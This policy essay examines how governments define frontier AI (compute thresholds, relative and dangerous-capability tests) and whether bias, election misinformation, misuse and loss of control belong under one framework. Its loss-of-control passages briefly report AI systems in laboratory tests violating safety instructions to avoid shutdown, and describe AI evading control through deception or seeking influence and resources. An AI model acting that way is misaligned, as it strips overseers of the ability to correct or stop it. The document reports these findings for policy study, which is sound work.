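# What counts as frontier AI, and whether bias, misinformation and loss of control belong in one framework

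## Frontier AI and the range of harms attributed to it

Governments use the term "frontier AI" for the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, learns from broad data and can do many different tasks, so the same model can draft a letter, write a program and answer a question about election law. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November 2023, applied the term to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Its examples were the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The models that qualify therefore change as the technology advances, and a frontier model from 2023 is now far behind the most capable ones.

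Anyone who writes a rule for frontier AI has to decide which models it covers and which harms it should prevent. Neither question has an agreed answer, and the second is more contentious because officials and researchers have attributed very different harms to these models, from a rejected job application to the permanent loss of human control over machines.

### How developers train a model

A general-purpose model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. Developers set the weights by training the model rather than writing them by hand. In the first stage, pre-training, they run enormous quantities of text (and often images and sound) through the model. The model predicts the next word, at first at random. A training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the weights slightly to make a better prediction more likely.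 After billions or trillions of examples, the model has absorbed a great deal of grammar, fact and opinion.

Frontier models also learn any imbalances in their training text. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), a panel of 40 experts warned that training on consolidated data may produce systems that reflect dominant languages and perspectives. The panel added that such models produce fluent text more easily than factual text.

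In the second stage, called fine-tuning or post-training, developers train the model further on a smaller, carefully chosen dataset and reward the answers that human reviewers prefer. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers also teach the model to refuse dangerous requests at this stage.

All of this is arithmetic. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation on numbers with decimal places, such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that went into training a model. Suppose that 20,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations a second for 50 days, which is about 4.32 million seconds. The total is then

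20,000 × 10^15 × 4.32 × 10^6 ≈ 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

(The similar abbreviation FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second.) The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training runs on roughly this scale, which use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

Lawmakers like to use training compute to decide which models to cover because a developer can count it before anyone has used the model, and several laws contain a compute threshold. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The UK government reported in 2023 that better algorithms had been halving the compute needed for a given performance about once a year. Bengio and colleagues found that more recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer when it is used.

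### Models and systems, developers and deployers

A model is the trained network, and a system combines one or more models with other software. People use systems. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, web access and other components. Many systems also contain filters that block harmful requests or answers. An AI agent is a system in which the software around the model, called a scaffold, lets it make a plan and carry it out step by step with tools such as a web browser. The danger of a model therefore depends partly on what somebody connects it to. An agent that has a company's passwords, for example, can act on a bad answer instead of just producing it.

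The company that trains a model is its developer. A deployer puts the model to use in a particular setting, as a bank does when its customer-service chatbot runs on another company's model. Often a third company buys access to the model from the developer and sells the deployer a finished product. The developer is best placed to test a model for dangerous knowledge before release, while the best company to notice bias in hiring shortlists is the employer that uses the model to produce them.

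### Five examples of harm

Hiring is the usual example of bias. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to screen job applications. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports his claim that the algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. According to Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (2026), the software allegedly blocked an applicant from more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him. These were still allegations in June 2026, when Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that Workday would have to face them. The claim is against the software's supplier, although the rejections took place at the companies that deployed it.

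Researchers can measure this kind of bias directly. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the basic method, which is to give a language model identical résumés under different names and ask how qualified each candidate is. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies a paired design to race, with 24,024 pairs of résumés for each model, one Black applicant and one White applicant to a pair. Its measure is the callback gap in percentage points:

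gap = [P(yes | White) − P(yes | Black)] × 100.

If a model approves 42% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants, the gap is only 2 points, but among 100,000 Black applicants it means 2,000 more rejections than there would be at the White rate. Screening software can cause this harm without a frontier model. It may run on a task-specific model, one that does a single job, and a rule confined to frontier models would not cover it.

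Misinformation is false information that spreads without intent to deceive, and chatbots produce it when voters ask them for help. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six chatbots on ordinary voters' questions about ten states before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The chatbots' answers were outdated or wrong 12% of the time in English and 18% of the time in Spanish. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4, a day late. Five of the six models told Arizona voters they had five business days after the election to fix a mismatched signature, but the law for 2026 allows five calendar days.

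The test was limited because de la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once and chose states partly for their recent rule changes. They also reached five of the six models through APIs, which may lack the safeguards of finished products, so their figures describe the models better than the systems voters use. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner also found errors in a larger project, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In an October 2026 sample, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

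Disinformation is falsehood spread on purpose. One of the claims tested in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) came from a Russian campaign to deflect blame after a military strike, as Google's Gemini correctly told the user. On average, the chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. In the remaining cases, a chatbot could help a campaign without its developer or deployer intending it. Propagandists can also use AI to write their material. Bengio and colleagues found that AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, but that AI was not yet widely used for manipulation outside the laboratory.

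Misuse is the deliberate use of AI for attacks, fraud or weapons. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations, and in one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same ability to repair the software. For biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build one. That is a reason for precaution, but it doesn't establish how much the difficulty of obtaining materials would still hold a novice back.

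The last example is loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It can result from misalignment, where a system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Using evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. By July 2026, the United Nations panel was reporting that AI systems in laboratory tests had violated their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, and that there were no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. People can also lose control gradually by handing over too many decisions to AI, without any system resisting.

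### The dimensions on which harms differ

The harms attributed to frontier AI differ in severity, probability, the number of people affected, whether anyone intends them, whether anyone can undo them, and the strength of the evidence for them. People often describe these harms as a spectrum, with bias at the mild end and loss of control at the extreme end, but a spectrum has only one axis and cannot represent all these differences.

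| Harm | Intent | Severity | People affected | Reversibility | Probability and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Usually none | Lost work and income | Potentially everyone the tool screens | Partial: compensation is possible | Measurable with paired résumés |
| False voting advice | None | A lost vote; in a close race, possibly the result | Anyone who relies on the answer | None once the polls close | Error rates known, lost votes not |
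| Disinformation campaign | Deliberate | False beliefs, weaker public trust | Potentially a whole electorate | Slow and uncertain | Campaigns documented, their effect hard to measure |
| AI-assisted attack | Deliberate | From stolen data to mass deaths | From one company to whole populations | Files often, deaths never | Strong for cyberattacks, indirect for biological ones |
| Loss of control | No human intent needed | From local damage to permanent loss of control | Potentially everyone | No clear way back in the full scenario | Laboratory tests and theory; probability disputed |

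The order of the harms depends on which column they are sorted by. One lost vote is less severe than a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital's computers, but it can be harder to reverse. The hospital may be able to restore its files, while a voter who turns up a day late has no remedy in that election. Sorting by intent puts biased hiring next to loss of control, because neither requires anyone to intend harm. Bengio and colleagues group risks partly by intent. They put systems that fabricate information under "malfunctions" with loss of control, and manipulation under malicious use with biological weapons.

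Probability and severity raise a difficulty of their own. The usual definition of risk combines the two, most simply by multiplication:

expected harm = probability × severity.

Suppose an attack would kill 10 million people and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. Its expected toll is 10,000 deaths, the same as that of many small failures certain to kill 10,000 people in total. But nobody has a record of such attacks from which to estimate that probability. If the probability could be anything from one in 100,000 to one in 100, the expected toll could be anything from 100 to 100,000 deaths, and the attack could rank far below the small failures or far above them.

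Strength of evidence therefore needs its own column, and it does not always fall as severity rises. Cybersecurity harms can be very large and, according to Bengio and colleagues, already have robust empirical evidence. For risks that depend on future capabilities, researchers must rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Such thin evidence is a poor basis for calling a harm either likely or unlikely.

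### A single framework and separate frameworks

A single framework would put all these harms under one law, institution or risk process. For example, a developer might have to test a new model for discrimination, false election information, help with weapons and resistance to shutdown, and send the results to one regulator, which would decide what to deal with first.

Under separate frameworks, discrimination law and election authorities might deal with the hiring tool and the voting advice, whichever model they used, while a specialist body tested the most capable models for weapons knowledge and loss of control. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit*, an introduction to the 2023 meeting, took this approach, focusing on misuse and loss of control and leaving bias and misinformation to other national and international processes.

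## Which models count as frontier: the definitions applied to real models

Any framework for frontier AI, whether it covers all the risks or only some, needs a rule for deciding which models it applies to. Governments, companies and researchers have based such rules on four criteria: how capable a model is compared with others, the dangerous things it might be able to do, the compute used to train it, and the size of its developer. A model can count as frontier under one rule but not another, and under some rules its status changes as it ages.

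### Relative capability

The UK government's 2023 definition compares a model with others of its time, requiring it to "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A few months earlier, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its founding definition required a frontier model to "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Without the word "match", this definition, read literally, covered none of the models the founders were already selling in July 2023, only better ones they might build later.

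If a model has to match the best one to count as frontier, then when one company releases a better model, its rivals' models stop qualifying that day, although they are as useful to a criminal as they were the day before. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by proposing independent audits of AI companies that cover any general-purpose model or system "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". To apply that test, an auditor has to work out when any model first did as well as the model in question does now. The answer can vary by subject, since a model might be three months behind in programming and eighteen months behind in biology.

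Relative definitions keep up with the technology without amendment. But a company planning a training run can't know whether the resulting model will count as frontier, because that depends on what its rivals release in the meantime.

### Dangerous capability

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, were the first to define the term at length for policymakers. The 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They defined frontier models as very capable foundation models that "could have dangerous capabilities", serious enough to put public safety and global security at severe risk. They gave four examples of such capabilities:

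- enabling a non-expert to design and make new biological or chemical weapons
- producing and spreading persuasive, personally tailored disinformation with little instruction
- carrying out cyberattacks that cause catastrophic harm
- evading human control through deception

Disinformation is therefore on the original list beside loss of control, while bias is not.

The definition includes models that "could" have such dangerous capabilities, even if nobody has shown that they do. Anderljung and colleagues judged that the models in use in 2023 did not yet appear to have them, but nobody could reliably predict which later model would. Several of the safeguards they proposed, such as a risk assessment before release, are useful only if they happen before anyone knows whether a model is that dangerous. They therefore advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models could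 be dangerous enough to need regulation.

The definition leaves out narrow models, even dangerous ones. For example, researchers once set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted rules would suit such systems better, since the harm would be intended or at least foreseen. They also admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation. To start identifying possible frontier models, they suggested looking at models trained with a very large amount of compute.

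### Training compute

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that no model on the market had reached. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, was trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fifth of the threshold. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

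President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but states have since written its main threshold into law. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, uses the same threshold.

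The EU AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, and uses it only as grounds for presuming that a model has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, which is close to the UK's relative definition. The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

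A developer can rebut the presumption through a process set out in the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The developer estimates the model's training compute before the main training run begins and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The notification can include evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model will be less capable than the most advanced models. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The standard for a successful rebuttal rises over time because the Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of capability.

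Neither threshold came from a measurement of danger. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, think the EU probably chose 10^25 to cover models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, finds no strong technical basis for any of these definitions. Both thresholds are powers of ten, and most of the leading models of 2023 and 2024 fall in the tenfold gap between them.

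### Developer size

The strictest rules in the state laws also depend on the developer's revenue. They apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue of about $500 million or more. New York's law originally set a minimum of $100 million in compute costs instead, but amendments in March 2026 replaced it with California's language.

A revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it is a poor guide to risk because a start-up can pay for an enormous training run with investors' money before it has sold anything. Under these laws, such a company would be a frontier developer but not a large one. A company that has never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations is not a frontier developer, even if it earns billions.

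### Estimating a model's compute

Anyone who knows two facts about a language model can estimate its training compute:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts, mostly weights. A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is roughly the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four.

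DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is a third of the EU threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

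The quick estimate of Llama's training compute is above the EU threshold and below the American one. Erben and colleagues compared it with a detailed calculation that allows for long training texts, which gave a figure only about 6% higher, 4.06 × 10^25.

The formula must use active parameters for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Using the total of 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

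Developers can also calculate from their hardware:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's advertised speed that training achieves, typically between 20% and 60%. At 40% utilisation, the total for the 50-day run in the earlier example would fall from 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP to 3.5 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree and differ by a factor of two at most. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30%, and an error of that size would not move DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.1 405B across either threshold.

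Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, well above both thresholds. It based the estimate on the training time, the available hardware and the company's statements. Estimates for other leading models are much less certain. Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, also from 2025, is 1.5 × 10^26, but it calls this speculative and thinks the true number is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. The model could therefore be above or below the American threshold. Epoch AI gives no figures for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but judges that they probably exceed 10^25. Developers know their own totals, but outsiders often cannot tell whether a state law covers a particular model.

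### The same models under the other definitions

Whether a model counts as frontier under a relative definition depends on the date, so the table applies the compute thresholds and the one-year margin as of December 2026. The last row is a hypothetical open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) released that month and as good as the best models were six months earlier.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25 (EU presumption) | Above 10^26 (US state laws) | Within a year of the best, December 2026 |
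|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | No |
| New open-weight model, six months behind | Depends on how its developer trained it | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |

Grok 3 shows how far the definitions can diverge. It is above both compute thresholds and will stay there, because its training compute can't decrease. But it is 22 months old, so even if it equalled the best models at release, it is now at least 22 months behind them. It is no longer a frontier model under the UK's definition or that of Brundage and colleagues. Developers of ageing models like this may also be able to rebut the presumption in EU law, because they need to show only that their model trails the most advanced ones at the time they notify the Commission.

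DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, by contrast, have been called frontier models but fall below the compute threshold in California's law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models. Its examples from March 2025 include both models, along with Grok 3. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, and Erben and colleagues estimate that this later stage used about 20% of the total training compute. That would bring R1 to roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold of 10^25. QwQ-32B has about 32 billion parameters, so it would have needed 52 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold, more than three times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. Later in 2025 California adopted the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which neither R1 nor QwQ-32B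 comes near.

The hypothetical open-weight model fails the UK's test because it does not match the best models. It passes the test of Brundage and colleagues by a margin of six months. The dangerous-capability definition, which includes models that "could" have such capabilities, probably covers it too. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help a novice build a biological weapon, and a model that performs better than those did could have the same capability, however far behind the leaders it is. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated such cases. They expected that regulators who had already identified dangerous systems would be able to recognise training runs likely to reproduce those capabilities without advancing the state of the art. Under a definition based on danger, a model counts as frontier for as long as the danger lasts, even though newer models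 would eventually exclude it from a relative definition.

ESM3, a model that works with proteins, was trained with about 10^24 FLOP. This is below both main thresholds, though it would have exceeded the 2023 order's lower threshold for biological models. Anderljung and colleagues would exclude ESM3 if it counted as a narrow model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it under Article 51, because that route has no compute threshold. But ESM3 must first qualify as a general-purpose model, which is difficult to show. The Commission's usual test is more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. It allows exceptions for models that can do a wide range of distinct tasks, so the case depends on whether many different tasks within biology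 are enough.

### Why compute and capability drift apart

A compute threshold works as long as more compute means a more capable model, which has been true across the history of language models. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 models in which those trained with more compute predicted the next word more accurately. They also cite studies that found a weaker link between compute and average performance across many tasks, and they warn that compute does not reliably predict performance on any single task. This seriously limits the threshold's usefulness in a law about danger, because designing a pathogen and breaking into a network are each specific tasks.

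Efficiency gains weaken the link further. If the compute needed for a given performance has kept halving every year, as the UK government reported in 2023, a result that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 took only

10^26 ÷ 2^3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

three years later. A developer could then build a model as capable as the ones the 2023 order was meant to catch and stay far below its threshold. To keep catching the same capabilities, lawmakers would have to lower the number.

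Distillation can also produce a capable model that falls below the compute thresholds. A developer trains a large "parent" model and uses its outputs to train a smaller "student". Suppose the parent has a trillion active parameters and is trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It then generates a trillion tokens of training data, at two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP in all. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, including that data, takes another 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer has to count the compute used to generate the data, unless the data is publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the parent. The student's total is therefore 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fortieth of the parent's and well below both thresholds, although the student may have much of the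 parent's ability. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the amendments of March 2026 removed that provision.

Developers can also use compute after training. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, and a developer can have a model try many times and keep the best attempt. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the compute thresholds in the EU Act and the 2023 order don't count this compute. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative, not experimental, so the real reduction could be much smaller. The user also pays for the extra compute with every question, though a criminal who needs only one good answer may find that acceptable.

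Erben and colleagues wrote that training thresholds would become useless if developers stopped training larger base models and instead improved old ones cheaply through post-training. In 2025 they saw no sign of this, because developers were still increasing their training compute. Bengio and colleagues later found that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from longer computation when models are used. This makes the scenario more plausible, though it doesn't show that training runs have stopped growing.

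### How many models the thresholds catch

Efficiency gains let capable models fall below a fixed threshold, while growth in training compute pushes more models above it. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the largest training run uses 64 to 125 times as much compute as the largest run three years earlier, so a threshold set at the earlier level no longer singles it out.

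By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and could not confidently place another 22 below that level. Only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its projections for the start of 2027 range from about 10 models if investment stalls to about 80 if it booms. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028.

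The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from just 12 developers, among them Google, Nvidia, Mistral and Huawei, and some of those may not offer their models in the EU. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. By this count, their assumption was reasonable in mid-2025. That range will be too low if many more companies can afford training runs of this size, which tends to happen as chips get cheaper.

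Epoch AI doesn't count variants that developers make by further training, so R1 and V3 count as one model in its projections. A regulator that counted such variants separately would have many more models to regulate.

### The EU threshold in 2026

Article 51 lets the Commission amend the threshold as technology changes, without new legislation. Erben and colleagues advised raising it to 10^26, because the existing threshold would cover too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk, and a regulator can thoroughly examine only a limited number. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, the higher threshold would have covered the two with estimates above 10^26 and perhaps some of those without an estimate.

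The Commission had not changed the threshold by autumn 2026. In February, an internal document listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The document also put off work on the criteria for designating models "with systemic risk", according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Ansari's survey of September 2026 and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, from October, still gave the threshold as 10^25.

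Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that put a model on the market before August 2025, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in 2026, including the rules for AI in hiring, but the National Law Review reports that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

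Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose, as Erben and colleagues point out. Regulators who want early notice of what the most advanced models can do should raise the threshold as training runs grow and concentrate on the top 10 or 20 models. If they instead want to control every model that reaches a certain level of capability, they should lower it as efficiency improves and accept a caseload that grows each year. The right threshold also depends on society's defences, since a capability may become less dangerous once companies have fixed the software it could attack.

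### Compute as a first filter, and the alternatives

The best argument for using compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts, while a capability test requires a finished model. Outsiders can check the estimate against records of chip use without seeing the model's design. High compute is also expensive, so the threshold exempts most small companies and university laboratories. Erben and colleagues accept that compute is an imperfect proxy but recommend it for selecting models for closer review. Ansari is more critical, but also considers it useful for screening, though insufficient by itself.

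If a compute threshold catches a harmless model, regulators can exempt it after a closer look, as the EU's rebuttal procedure allows. Missing a dangerous model is a bigger problem, because it might never be examined. The EU can designate such a model even if it is below the threshold, but the Commission has to learn of it first and has put off work on the criteria. Under the state laws, a model below 10^26 operations is not a frontier model.

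A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring capability directly. It would combine a model's scores on varied tests of science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge into one measure. The weights would come from principal components analysis, which finds the main pattern in how scores differ between models. Regulators would then compare the result with that of a reference model they choose. This would catch a distilled model that performs like the model it was distilled from. However, the measure could not guide developers before training, and the tests would need replacing whenever the best models began to score close to full marks.

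In an August 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, Michelle Lopes Maldonado proposed that Congress direct the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to write a definition based on the capabilities that matter for the risks in question, consult companies, and revise the definition regularly. That would let the definition keep up with the technology, and it could prevent the states' definitions from diverging. But the companies consulted would have an interest in a narrow definition, and the rules might change while a developer was halfway through a training run. CAISI would probably still need to use a compute threshold to decide which developers must report, and then its own tests to decide which models stay covered.

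Andrew Strait, then at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, raised a more basic objection to the word "frontier", which none of these proposals answers. They argued that the frontier keeps moving and that rules aimed at it exempt the models people already use. The objection applies most strongly to the Frontier Model Forum's definition, which covered only models better than any in existence. The UK's wording includes the current best models but drops them as soon as better ones appear, even though a company may keep using an older model to screen job applicants for years. A fixed compute threshold avoids this problem because a model above it stays above it, but it never covers the small models that many deployers use.

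Anderljung and colleagues wanted frontier regulation to be one part of a broader policy and wrote that governments should also urgently address the risks of existing systems. If a government does both, a narrow definition of the frontier exempts older models only from the extra rules for the most advanced ones. The objection that a narrow definition leaves out older models is much stronger against a government that focuses mainly on the frontier and leaves everything else to existing bodies.

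## The UK's 2023 paper and summit: one list of risks and a narrower agenda

In autumn 2023 the UK government published a discussion paper that covered a wider range of frontier AI harms than the agenda of the summit it was written for. In late September the government had announced that the AI Safety Summit, which it would host at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, would concentrate on misuse and loss of control. The paper, published on 25 October, also covered bias, false information and job losses. Eight outside experts commented on the paper, which did not commit ministers to any policy.

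### The discussion paper

Officials began with what they called cross-cutting risk factors, conditions that could make many different harms worse. Some of these are technical. Users can ask a general-purpose model for almost anything, so developers cannot test every use in advance, and models often fail in situations unlike their training data. Developers also face the "specification problem", because nobody can write a goal such as "treat applicants fairly" directly in code. Training on human preferences only approximates the goal, and the model may learn something its developers didn't intend. Developers can't find such an error by inspecting the model, because its hundreds of billions of parameters don't correspond neatly to ideas a person would recognise. After an open-weight model is released, people can run it privately and cheaply remove its safety features, probably without anyone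 noticing.

Other factors concern companies and institutions. In 2023 the AI industry had no established safety standards, and the UK government compared developers' incentives with those of companies that emit carbon. Suppose a company can earn £10 million by releasing a model a month early, but the early release would cause £50 million of harm, of which the company would pay for only £2 million. The company would gain £8 million, while society as a whole, including the company, would lose £40 million. The calculation is the same whether the harm is unfair loan refusals or stolen data. Competition makes it even harder to delay a release, since a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Officials also worried that a few companies might dominate the market, leaving people with less choice and less say over their personal data.

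The paper groups the harms under three headings. One of them, "societal harms", covers false information, labour market disruption and bias. Officials warned that removing race and gender from the training data does little to prevent bias, because a model can infer them from names and places. Future models might also learn from biased text that earlier models wrote. Workers in IT, finance and law seemed most exposed to job losses, but officials were unsure whether new kinds of work would make up for them.

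"Misuse" covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. Officials thought existing models had a limited effect on biological and chemical risks, and pointed out that studies had not yet checked whether a model helped more than an ordinary web search.

Officials described two routes to loss of control. First, people might hand over important decisions because AI is cheaper or more effective than human staff, and later find it too difficult to take them back. Second, AI systems might actively seek influence, which would require both a disposition to reduce human control and the capability to succeed against countermeasures. The evidence for the first route included existing harms from ordinary products, such as recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients. Officials also described bias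 as a kind of alignment problem.

Officials put false information under two headings, divided by intent. The societal harms heading covers unintended cases, such as a chatbot inventing a fact that a user passes on in good faith, or suggesting a toxic substance as medicine. It also covers the concern that search engines that answer questions directly may draw readers away from the news organisations that debunk falsehoods. The misuse heading covers the deliberate use of a model to produce cheap, realistic falsehoods tailored to individual readers. Officials cited an experiment in which people could distinguish text by GPT-3, a 2020 model, from human writing only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

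The division is useful because the remedies differ. A developer can train a model to invent fewer facts, but to stop a propagandist, the developer has to work out what a user intends to do with an ordinary paragraph. A fake video can still belong under both headings if a propagandist makes it and people who believe it share it.

Persuasion appears a third time, under loss of control. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from an opinionated language model, and afterwards they agreed with the model's opinion considerably more often. Officials took this as an early sign of a capability that an AI system could use to gain influence. They also listed hacking under both misuse, when a criminal directs it, and loss of control, when an AI system might do it to get money or computing power. The headings group risks by who or what causes the harm, so the same capability can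 appear under all of them.

*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a companion paper from the Government Office for Science, lists eight categories of risk instead of three. They include new capabilities for malicious users, biased decisions by a model that performs badly, unintended interactions between AI systems, overreliance and loss of control. The eighth is that public concern about AI could keep society from benefiting from it.

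### The summit's agenda

In its introduction to the summit, the UK government defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological or economic. A biased hiring tool is a safety problem under this definition, so the definition does not explain why the agenda omitted bias.

The government selected misuse and loss of control for the summit because it thought these harms most likely to arise at the frontier, where capabilities were changing fast and were hard to predict. It argued that misinformation, bias and mass automation were "best addressed" by existing international processes and by each country at home. It named the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries had begun that year. In the UK, it pointed to its own white paper on AI regulation.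 The government did not want to duplicate this work, and it wanted only about 100 people at the summit to keep the discussion focused.

This introduction assigned "misinformation" to other bodies without separating accidental falsehoods from deliberate ones. A month later, officials put disinformation under misuse in the discussion paper, and misuse was one of the two subjects on the summit's agenda. A fake video of an election candidate was therefore outside the summit's focus according to the introduction but within it according to the discussion paper.

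### How social harms returned

According to the UK government's summary of 24 events held to prepare for the summit, participants broadly agreed with the risks on the agenda but added others, including social harms such as deepfakes, fraud, job losses and discrimination. The summary says they also pointed out that these added risks did not come only from the most advanced models.

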